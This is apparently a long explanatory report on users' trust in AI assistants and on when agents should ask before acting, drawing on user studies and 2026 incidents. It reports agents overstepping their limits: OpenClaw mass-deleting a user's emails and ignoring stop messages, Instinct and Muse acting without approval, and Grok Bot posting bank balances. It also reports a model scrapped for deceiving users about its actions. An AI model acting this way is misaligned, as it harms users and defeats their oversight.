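Users have to decide how closely to check an assistant's work, however it finds out what they want. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. For example, if an assistant almost always sets alarms correctly but sometimes misjudges the tone of an email, its user should check the emails but doesn't need to check the alarms. One error is *overtrust*, where users give an assistant a vague request and accept the result without checking it. The other is *abandonment*, where they give up on an assistant that would have helped them, perhaps after seeing it make a mistake.

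Promising users an assistant that never needs to ask what they want could lead them to rely on it too much or abandon it too soon. Users have little reason to check the assistant's work while they believe the promise, and may have little reason to keep using it if they stop believing.

### Assistants that could tell jokes

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana in the winter of 2014 to 2015. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for example by looking for its hidden jokes. One user said that Siri "nailed the jokes" but had trouble with her requests.

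The jokes drew people in, but Luger and Sellen argue that the humour also made the assistants seem more intelligent than they were. People who knew little about technology tended to expect the most, and some blamed themselves when a request failed. Google Now's users saw it as a search tool without a personality, and their expectations were more accurate. Only five of the 14 participants used it, so this is weak evidence that humour caused the unrealistic expectations, though critics had made a similar complaint about Clippy.

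After an assistant failed at an important task a few times, usually between two and six, users made up their minds about it. One recalled giving Siri the benefit of the doubt before deciding "no, you're always going to be rubbish". Most people kept the assistant but used it only for simple things such as reminders, alarms and the weather. One man gave up booking cinema tickets through Siri after several attempts. Others wouldn't let an assistant make calls in case it rang the wrong person. Everyone wanted to see a complex task on the screen before trusting that the assistant had got it right.

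Cutting back to simple tasks was a fairly good match for what these assistants could do in 2015. But half of the users said they didn't know what their assistant could do, and most weren't sure whether it learned. Someone who stops trying harder tasks may not notice when the assistant becomes able to do them.

### An email assistant that was wrong half the time

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested whether people tolerate mistakes more readily if they know what to expect. They built a copy of the Outlook inbox with an assistant that highlighted sentences it took for meeting requests. When the user clicked a highlight, the assistant offered to put the meeting in the calendar, with the date and time filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the details by hand. In a pretest, people expected the assistant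 to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers made it right only 50% of the time so that it would disappoint most users.

They tried three ways of setting expectations before people used the assistant:

- **Stated accuracy:** a half-filled dial showing the figure 50%, with a sentence to explain it.
- **Explanation by example:** four sentences, from an obvious meeting request to one that probably wasn't a request, with the assistant's decision on each. The assistant arguably got one wrong, since it didn't count "Can we discuss in the morning?" as a request.
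- **A user control:** a slider that ran from fewer detections, with some requests missed, to more detections, with some false alarms.

The first experiment measured only what people expected after a short demonstration, and its analysis included 116 people. Those who were told the assistant was wrong half the time still expected it to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who weren't told. The examples raised people's ratings of how well they understood the assistant from 5.4 to 5.9 out of 7, and the slider raised their feeling of control from 4.7 to 5.6.

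In the second experiment, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Some used a version whose errors were mostly false alarms, and others used one that mostly missed requests.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users perceived it | 71% | 58% |
| Users' acceptance of the assistant, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

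Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the opposite result, because designers generally believed that false alarms annoy people more. They suggest that users preferred false alarms because they could ignore a wrong highlight at a glance, but had to read more carefully and enter the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request. In terms of Horvitz's thresholds, unwanted help did little harm and wanted help saved a lot of work, so the assistant was right to offer help even when it was unsure.

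The comparison isn't quite fair, because people with the version that mostly missed requests had more meetings to schedule. Both versions correctly highlighted five requests, so the emails must have contained 13 real requests in that version and seven in the other. The extra meetings may also have made people like that version less.

Setting expectations helped only in the version with more misses. People who had seen one of the three designs rated their acceptance of that version at 5.2 on average, compared with 4.6 for people who had seen none. Their average satisfaction was 4.4, compared with 3.9. The other version already seemed about as accurate as people had expected, so there was little disappointment to prevent.

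Of the three designs, only the slider had a clear effect on its own, and only 18 people used it in that version. The slider apparently didn't change what the assistant did, because the researchers had set the errors in advance. Setting expectations also didn't make people faster or more accurate at the task. A company could therefore use a control like this to make a poor assistant more acceptable without improving it.

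These results apply best to assistants that only make suggestions. If an agent wrongly detects a meeting and sends invitations to six colleagues, the user can't easily ignore the false alarm. A needless clarifying question falls between these cases, because it does no lasting damage but the work may stop until the user answers.

### Plans that look reasonable

Agents built on language models often show the user a plan and ask for approval of each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this calibrates users' trust in the agent. The study gave 248 people six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

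Participants said whether they trusted each plan, and the researchers counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. In each group, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust on the three tasks where the agent's original plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% did on the three where it was flawed. The average over all six tasks was 50%, the score someone would get by trusting every original plan without reading it.

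Letting people edit the plan or correct the agent's actions didn't improve these scores and made the work more demanding, but it did improve some results. For the trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to about 23%. But people who could edit a correct plan for setting alarms sometimes spoiled it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail, though people's readiness to believe a plausible plan may have changed less.

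Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the same readiness in people familiar with agents. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of those users noticed. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State. The agent assumed they didn't instead of asking, and only two people noticed.

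In the second study, 12 people judged whether finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

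The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with another group of 12. People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer display may therefore increase overtrust if it makes users feel they have checked more than they have.

Users can also be dissatisfied with an agent that asks for approval if it has already made the choices they care about. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, OpenAI's agent Operator asked people to confirm sensitive actions such as placing an order. Participants were still frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them.

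### What people do after a mistake

A visible mistake can reduce overtrust, but the effect may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a fault that the check missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

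Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the fault (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), so the time they spent was a better guide to how well they had checked than their confidence was.

When a hidden fault came immediately after a visible failure, people found it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task separated the two, they found it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it still suggests that a single success can be enough to bring back old habits. One person in the researchers' earlier interviews described doing this deliberately: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

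The same interviews link overtrust to vague requests. Several of the 12 interviewees associated inattention with short or incomplete prompts, and one contrasted the long prompts they wrote when thinking with a quick "Can you do this?" Because the interviews rely on recollection and a short request may just be efficient, they don't prove that trusting an assistant makes people vaguer. If it does, overtrust would create more gaps in requests and make users less likely to notice how the assistant filled them.

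Experience with agents doesn't seem to help people catch errors. In the programming study, prior use of agents was unrelated to how many hidden faults people fixed. Skill in the programming language did help, with beginners fixing 17% of these faults and advanced programmers 57%. A study by He and colleagues found that people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's results were right. Someone who delegates an errand knows their own preferences, so they may easily notice a hotel they would hate, but they may know nothing about how an aquarium sets its prices.

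There is less evidence that people abandon an assistant after one visible mistake. Siri users typically tolerated several failures, then gave up on the task rather than the assistant. They were less forgiving when a failure interrupted something else, such as driving or childcare. Participants in Kocielnik and colleagues' study saw 10 errors in 20 emails and still rated their acceptance above the scale's midpoint. A participant in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) complained that ChatGPT answered simple questions inconsistently, but concluded only that "I don't trust it as much".

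None of these people had paid an assistant to book something important, and a booking mistake that ruins a holiday may end someone's trust in an assistant even if ten wrong highlights don't. Lessin could therefore still be right that such customers leave after a few mistakes. The programming study doesn't test this either, because its participants had to keep using the agent.

### Whether a question seems careful or incompetent

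A question from an assistant could suggest that it cares what the user wants or that it can't do the job. The most direct evidence comes from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026). They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, finding an apartment or arranging a dinner with friends. The assistant asked half of the participants two clarifying questions before making a recommendation and gave the other half a recommendation immediately.

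Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but might prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it. Every participant saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each failed to meet one of them. A faulty recommendation might be for a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

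| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

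These results suggest that users see a good question as a sign of care. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and few found them much effort to answer. General trust in the assistant didn't change significantly, although most of those who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the recommendation more. In the browser study, six of the 12 participants liked the agent's clarifying questions or wanted more of them, preferably grouped into one interruption.

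But these were unusually good questions. The researchers generated 54, chose the best 18, and gave each one two answers with the advantages and disadvantages spelled out. Participants were also being paid for their attention. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research on web search in which poor clarifying questions hindered people. An assistant may well seem incompetent if it asks for an address it already has or asks the same thing twice, but this experiment didn't test questions like that.

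The questions also made people check less. Among those who answered them, acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 for faulty ones. They were more willing to accept recommendations in general, but hardly better at telling correct ones from faulty ones. Some of the increase was justified, because the recommendations now matched their preferences and fewer people asked for changes as a matter of taste.

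The position of the fault shows that overtrust also contributed. People accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the part that the assistant hadn't asked about. The second figure is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the installation was settled because they had discussed it, or may have seen their own choice in the recommendation and read no further. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

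The rule for asking derived from Horvitz's work leaves out this drawback of questions. At the rates in this experiment, if an assistant got 10 recommendations in 100 wrong, users who had answered no questions would accept about four of the 10. If they had answered questions first and the assistant still made 10 mistakes, they would accept about five. The questions would have to cut the mistakes by at least a quarter, to 7.5, before users accepted fewer of them than they would have without questions.

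Questions can do this only if most of the mistakes come from missing information. They can't prevent the late delivery, because the user had already stated the deadline. If most of an assistant's mistakes are like the late delivery, asking more questions could make users happier while they accept more errors.

Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant check most carefully the parts of its work it has asked about, since users are likely to check those least. It could also tell the user which requirements it has checked and what it is still assuming. For the lock, it would confirm that the user can install this model without help, then warn them that the lock will arrive a week too late.

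## Instinct and OpenClaw: agents that acted without asking

Participants in an experiment have little to lose when an assistant mishandles an invented errand. In 2026, however, several people reported that agents with access to their real mail or money had acted without approval. These reports don't by themselves show that assistants should ask more questions, because an agent can go against its user's wishes for different reasons, and asking fixes only some of them.

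Suppose an assistant books a steakhouse for a host with a vegetarian guest. If the host never mentioned the guest's diet and the assistant never asked, the preference was *never elicited*. If the host mentioned it but the assistant no longer had that information when it booked, the preference was *stated but lost*. If the assistant had a note about the diet in its context when it booked, the preference was *known but not followed*. A clarifying question would have helped only in the first case, because in the other two the host had already given the answer.

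### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Fortune (2026) quotes the start of its website's list of services: "Clears your inbox". On Monday 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her emails against her orders. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts at length, and they give this sequence:

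1. For weeks, Yue used the agent on a small test inbox, and it worked well.
2. She then gave it her real inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to."
3. The real inbox was so big that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software summarises the older part of a session to make room for more text. Yue's instruction didn't survive.
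4. The agent started deleting emails in bulk, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone.
5. She ran to the Mac mini that the agent was running on and shut down all its processes.

Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. TechBriefly's figure fits best with Yue's account of stopping the agent partway.

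Yue had told the agent exactly how much it could do, so a clarifying question would have told it nothing new, but her instruction was lost during compaction. She did not see this problem in her test inbox because it was too small to trigger compaction. She admitted to a "rookie mistake" and to overconfidence after weeks of success. Her trust may have been well calibrated for the small inbox, but she had never tested the agent under the conditions the large one created.

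Compaction is especially risky for instructions like hers that combine a task with a limit. A summary might keep the task, sorting emails to archive or delete, but omit the limit. The agent would then seem to have permission to delete. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because Yue's posts don't include the summary. Another X user suspected that standing instructions to be proactive were to blame. Yue replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find before the incident, but might have missed something.

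Even without her instruction, the agent had good reason to check with her. If it was 95% sure about each of 200 deletions, it could expect about ten mistakes. Asking about each email separately would have been too tedious, but the agent could have listed them all in a single approval request. Such a request can also protect the user when the agent has lost an instruction, although it makes the user repeat a decision and works only if the user reads the list.

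The agent also did not stop when told to. TechBriefly describes screenshots in which Yue typed "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the agent received these messages while it was still deleting, it had her instruction and did not follow it. The messages may instead have waited in a queue until the agent finished. Either way, Yue needed a stop button that worked from her phone.

Afterwards, the agent apologised and saved a rule that it must get explicit approval before any bulk operation on email. A saved rule is safer than a remark in a conversation if the software loads it into every session. But the model still has to follow it, and in the tests of interaction preferences, models often didn't follow settings they had been given. If the software itself blocks deletion until the user confirms, the protection works even when the model forgets or ignores the rule.

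### The email that Instinct sent

Instinct is an invitation-only assistant from the start-up Spear Street Technology. Users message it by text or WhatsApp, and it can work in their email, calendar and other accounts. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported its best-known mistake: Instinct "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* dates the mistake to 21 August 2026. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her explanation that even a harmless email mattered because each successful action earns a little trust, but one "unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero".

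Stanton objected to not seeing the email before it was sent, rather than to what it said, so her complaint was about an interaction preference. Her post doesn't mention any earlier instruction to check with her. If she hadn't given one, Instinct could have learned her preference by asking, when she connected her account, whether she wanted to approve emails before they went out. If she had, Instinct either lost the instruction or didn't follow it, and the question would have been redundant.

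A good default might also have prevented the problem without the assistant having to ask. Most new users probably want to see emails before the assistant sends them, and those who don't can change the setting. Anthropic took this approach in the same week. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages without the user's approval, but only if the user enables it.

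Spear Street Technology responded that it took its first users' security worries seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions, according to the AI Incident Database. The company's terms also drew criticism. They gave it a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce and modify users' materials, including to train AI models, according to The AI Downside, an anonymous website that collects complaints about AI.

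Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, is narrower on training. It rules out training on data received directly from Google's email, calendar and document services, and lets users opt out of most training on other data. It describes an assistant that "thinks, plans, and acts", and lists acting on the user's behalf as one purpose of collecting the Google data. Someone who connects a mailbox mainly for a morning summary therefore also gives the assistant a way to write to people. The assistant can't reliably infer from consent to read a mailbox whether the user wants to approve each message.

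Others liked Instinct because it went ahead with tasks. The AI Downside acknowledges that testers called it "magic", and investors reportedly valued the company at about $2.5 billion. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes handing over chores that would otherwise have waited. Instinct watched flight prices, contacted airlines to claim missing points, collected insurance quotes and shortlisted places to stay for a bachelor trip. It also made an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor had offered within Bhatia's budget.

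For most of these chores, the assistant had little need to ask what the user wanted. A traveller who is owed airline points wants them, and a shortlist leaves the choice of hotel to the user. But in the same month, Instinct sent a company's press representative a reply that Bhatia was still drafting, before Bhatia had approved the final wording. Bhatia's work on the draft was evidence of what Bhatia wanted, but Instinct may have mistaken a comment on it for permission to send. Instinct could have prevented this by asking "Send this version?", but not by asking what the reply should say.

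### Bank balances in a company channel

In another case, the user's preference hardly needed stating. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 7 October that Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had posted the personal bank balances of Shane Mac, a founder and investor, in his company's Slack. Mac had connected the bot to his bank. The post, a "monthly financial audit", appeared under his own name in the executives' channel and included his spending on septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the bot replied that the mistake was its own and that it would delete the post if it was still there.

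Almost nobody wants colleagues to see their bank balance, so an assistant should assume, without asking, that its user doesn't either. In *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, Ancell (2026) links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. If that was the cause, the best remedy is to keep private files away from agents that write to shared channels. The case comes closest to one in which an agent knew a preference but didn't follow it, although the bot's apology afterwards doesn't show that it considered the preference before posting.

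Mac could still have caught the mistake if he had been asked to approve each post to a shared channel and had looked at what he was approving. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), the launch announcement of 2 November, promised bots that take on work "without being asked" and bring people in when a decision needs their judgment. The same month, Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reported a security researcher's concern that Grok Bot acts in the background without approval.

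### Who withdrew access and who stayed

Stanton disconnected her email after Instinct's message, but the assistant may still have kept old copies. The AI Incident Database records that it did so in Claire Vo's case. Another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool after public complaints.

Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by a company with a rival assistant, lists failures that users of Instinct and Meta's Muse reported. One man let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a day. He said it gave a buyer his home address and agreed to a price he hadn't approved, and that he found out only after the buyer had come and gone. A technology writer who saw the report deleted the app because of it.

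Bhatia kept using Instinct but told it to always ask for permission, and ended the month both impressed and alarmed. After a bad experience, Bhatia had given Instinct an interaction preference to store. Yue had given OpenClaw a very similar instruction, so the value of Bhatia's depends on whether Instinct keeps it and acts on it.

Some users were more attached to their agents. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that his OpenClaw agent did eight hours of work while he slept, including booking his travel. When the computer it ran on went offline for six hours, he "felt withdrawal". Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. Goldman recounts that the agent emailed the cleaner to agree a time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told him it was done.

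Greenstein was delighted when his agent, like Stanton's, sent emails on its own, though he thought that OpenClaw "shouldn't feel safe for most people". Someone who asks for a dry-cleaning collection expects the assistant to contact the cleaner, and a clumsy message to a cleaner does little harm. An investor's emails to founders or partners can do much more harm. Requiring approval for every email would have protected Stanton but spoiled Greenstein's errand, so an assistant has to learn which messages its user wants to see before they are sent.

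These accounts are very thin evidence about users in general. They come from a handful of people, mostly founders, investors, executives and journalists, who wrote about agents because something had gone unusually well or badly. Dramatic failures also get more attention than routine successes. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune. Stanton's reaction fits Lessin's prediction that customers of digital assistants leave after a few mistakes, but Bhatia's doesn't. The accounts show that such failures happen and drive some people away, but not how often, because none of them gives the number of users who withdrew access or the number of emails that agents sent without any complaint.

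### Scoring errands and permission together

Counting failures requires a test that puts every assistant in the same situations. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) presents one that measures whether an assistant finishes errands and whether it does only what the user agreed to. All five researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants they tested.

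The assistants worked in a simulated world of shops, restaurants, clinics and other businesses with their own websites, inboxes and phone lines. Simulated friends, landlords and vendors wrote back to them. A language model played the user and answered questions from an intention that the researchers had fixed in advance, but never volunteered the answer. Each of these tasks ran three times:

- **104 errands** tested completion. They included setbacks such as a vendor who never replied, and an assistant that gave up early failed.
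- **60 trap tasks** tempted the assistant to overstep. For example, a user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft that they haven't approved for sending, so the assistant should ask first.
- **147 controls** matched the traps except for one detail that made acting right. An assistant that refused everything would pass the traps but fail these.

The traps cover more than missing preferences. The remark about Dana is ambiguous, so asking a question helps. In other tasks, the assistant has to remember a limit the user set two messages earlier, which OpenClaw failed to do with Yue's instruction. Others involve a private detail, such as a relative's diagnosis, that could end up in a group email. The assistant can usually tell from the situation that it should leave the detail out.

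The researchers tested three language models with little more than an instruction to act for the user. They also tested OpenClaw as installed and two versions of Fo. Fo adds a *harness* (instructions, tools and other software around the language model) and *guardrails*, which check actions before they take effect.

| System | Errands completed | Traps with no violation | Controls passed | User's replies per trap run |
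|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 |

The paper's "trust rate" is the share of traps in which the assistant committed no violation. It measures the assistant's conduct, not whether users' trust in it is calibrated.

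Fo had most of its advantage even without the guardrails. With the harness, the assistant was more likely to ask before accepting a new fee or deposit. When delivery costs pushed an order over budget, it stopped at the checkout, while the base model paid and reported the overspending afterwards. The budget was known in both cases, so the base model had failed to follow a known user preference.

The guardrails raised the trust rate by six percentage points but didn't improve the assistant's own choices. It still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, such as one to a landlord the user was only complaining about. A guardrail held that email, and the assistant asked the user, who could refuse. In most of the messages it changed, the guardrail for private details removed something the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates.

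Fo also asked questions it could have avoided. When a request depended on the user's contacts, the base model searched the address book first. With the harness, the assistant often looked only in its memory of the user and, if it found nothing there, asked the user or wrote its response without the missing information.

These results deserve some caution because Wajo designed the test, built the best-scoring system and chose what to count. OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo, which explains part of its low completion rate. Eleven per cent of the simulated user's decisions were wrong, and the researchers excluded 32 runs in which a wrong answer changed the grade. The researchers did declare their main comparison before the runs, and they published Fo's slightly worse score on the controls. They plan to release the tasks and graders so others can check the results. Wajo was less careful with a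 chart in its blog post, which shows Muse and Instinct beside the tested systems even though the company positioned them by judgment without measuring them.

Fo had about 19 fewer violations per 100 trap runs than Claude Opus 5.5, the base model with the best trust rate, but the user replied about 40 more times, or roughly two extra replies for each violation avoided. The user also sent about 26 more replies per 100 control runs, where the answer was always yes. Olieslagers and colleagues note that the simulated user replied to reports as well as questions, so replies are only an approximate count of questions.

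Everyday errands probably contain fewer traps than this test. If one situation in ten were a trap and the same rates held, Fo's user would send about 14 or 15 extra replies for each violation avoided. Stanton would probably have accepted the extra replies to keep an assistant from writing to her contacts unprompted, but Greenstein might not have if most of the messages were about when to collect his shirts.

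## OpenAI's Dots: how one product divides acting, asking and remembering

No fixed approval rule would have suited both Stanton and Greenstein. In OpenAI's Dots, users set part of the rule themselves. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 at its developer conference, DevDay. Each user gets one agent, called a *dot*, which appears in ChatGPT as a colourful character and keeps working between conversations. At first, a dot on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of the cheaper ChatGPT Plus.

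### The promise and the controls

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, describes agents "built to handle everything". The December announcement, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, adds that they "find ways to help before you ask". According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the conference that the helpers people grew up watching in movies inspired this one, and compared using it to delegating work to a chief of staff. The Japanese launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), says a dot's real value comes when it delivers work before the user thinks to ask for it, done as the user would have done it.

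These promises are mostly about who starts the work. A dot that spots an overcharge unprompted and then waits for permission to complain is proactive but not fully autonomous. OpenAI's documents give the user a large role in what happens next. *Getting started with your dot* tells users to give the dot a goal and share the context, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists rules and checks on the dot's actions.

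| Part of the design | What it contributes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and context | What the user is trying to achieve | At the start, or when the user changes direction |
| ChatGPT memory | Information from earlier conversations | At the start |
| Feedback | What the user thought of the work | During the work or afterwards |
| Custom Rules | The user's preferences about what the dot does | In advance |
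| A separate check | A chance to stop a bad action | Just before the dot acts |
| Purchase approval | A yes or no from the user | Just before the dot pays |

Only the first four give the dot new information about what the user wants before it chooses an action. A separate check can catch an action that breaks a rule or that hardly anyone would want, such as posting a bank balance to colleagues. But no check can compare an action with a preference the user has never expressed. The guardrails in Wajo's test had the same limit.

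Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that the December update also added a view of the dot's background work, where users can monitor, stop or redirect its tasks. A similar view might have helped Yue when she was trying to stop OpenClaw from her phone.

Approval and feedback both depend on the agent describing its work honestly. If an agent says it has only drafted a letter that it has already sent, the user's corrections come too late. Dots launched on a model called GPT-6 Astra. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it had scrapped the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

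### A refund on a television

In one of OpenAI's examples, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In practice, the errand would probably take a few more steps, and the user's preferences would affect only some of them.

| Step | Does the user's preference matter? |
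|---|---|
| Find the receipt in the user's email | Yes: the user decides whether to connect the account |
| Notice the lower price | Hardly: almost everyone would want the dot to notice |
| Check the price-match policy | No: the policy is a fact that the dot can look up |
| Tell the user | Yes: someone who welcomes a message about $300 may not want one about $5 |
| Get approval | Yes: a few users won't want to make the claim |
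| Send the request | Yes, if the shop offers a choice, such as $300 in cash or $330 in store credit |
| Remember the result | Yes: the user may or may not want the dot to claim without approval next time |

The few who would refuse may have reasons that appear in no record, such as planning to return the television and buy a bigger one, or being friends with the shop's owner. But suppose that 98 users in 100 want the $300 refund, that reading the message takes attention worth $1, and that one user in 20 misses it until the shop's deadline has passed. Waiting for approval then costs an average of about $16 per user, nearly all of it in lost refunds. To justify waiting, an unwanted claim would have to do nearly $800 of harm to each of the two users who didn't want it, and it is hard to see how a polite request to a shop could do that much.

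So the dot would learn little by asking, and on these numbers it should make the claim and report afterwards. OpenAI may have other reasons for requiring approval. The claim goes to another business in the user's name, and some users would object to that even if they wanted the money.

OpenAI's internet bill example begins in much the same way, with the dot noticing an unexpected increase and looking for a better deal. Keverenge describes this as a standing assignment, which the user gives once. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* says there is a big difference between finding a better deal and signing the user up with a new provider. Searching doesn't commit the user to anything, but a new contract involves trade-offs between price, speed, contract length and the risk of a day without service. A competent stranger with the user's records would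 probably have to ask about at least one of these.

### Six approvals and a bad contract

Suppose an agent does go on to change the provider. The user makes video calls from home all day and expects to move in four months, but hasn't mentioned either fact anywhere the agent can look. The agent makes six requests:

1. May I search your email for the latest bill?
2. May I sign in to your provider's website?
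3. May I give your address to three other companies to get quotes?
4. May I open an account with the cheapest one?
5. May I fill in the order form?
6. The total is $38 a month. Do you approve?

The user taps yes six times and gets a 24-month internet contract with slow uploads. The agent had permission for everything it did but never found out what the user needs from the connection. Asking "Do you expect to move in the next two years?" would have ruled out the contract.

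That clarifying question would have shaped the agent's choice, while the approval requests only checked steps it had already chosen. The first five requests couldn't have helped because a user about to move and one staying for ten years would both have approved them. The sixth could have helped if it had mentioned the length of the contract and the user had stopped to think about it.

An agent may learn little even from a refusal. Suppose there are ten suitable offers and the agent has no idea which one the user wants. If it proposes them one at a time and the user just says no to the wrong ones, it will need 5.5 proposals on average to reach the right one. It would need at most four questions if each ruled out about half of the remaining offers, for example by asking whether a long contract is acceptable. This comparison understates how well approval requests work, since a good assistant's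 first proposal is much better than a random pick and people often explain why they refuse. If the first proposal is right nine times in ten, showing it to the user is quicker than asking anything beforehand.

Users approve purchases in Dots through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a token that stands in for the card details. This protects well against unauthorised spending, and the item list gives the user a chance to catch a wrong size or a duplicate. But the security check only confirms who approved the purchase, and a user who sees one broadband contract and its price won't necessarily realise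 that another would have suited them better.

An approval request can also work as a clarifying question if it shows the alternative. The agent could write, "The cheapest deal is $38 a month for two years. For $46 you can leave at any time. Which would you prefer?" This takes the user a few seconds longer to read than a request to approve $38, but it brings up the one fact that matters, the two-year commitment. It could replace several of the earlier requests if the user had already given the agent permission to look for quotes.

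OpenAI also gives users a way to work out what they want. They can talk to a dot by voice to sort out their thoughts, and use it to explore ideas as well as to give instructions. Such a conversation could help someone form a preference about a holiday or a new job. But the user has to notice that they haven't decided yet, and the person with the internet bill may think "find me a better deal" covers everything.

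### What early users report

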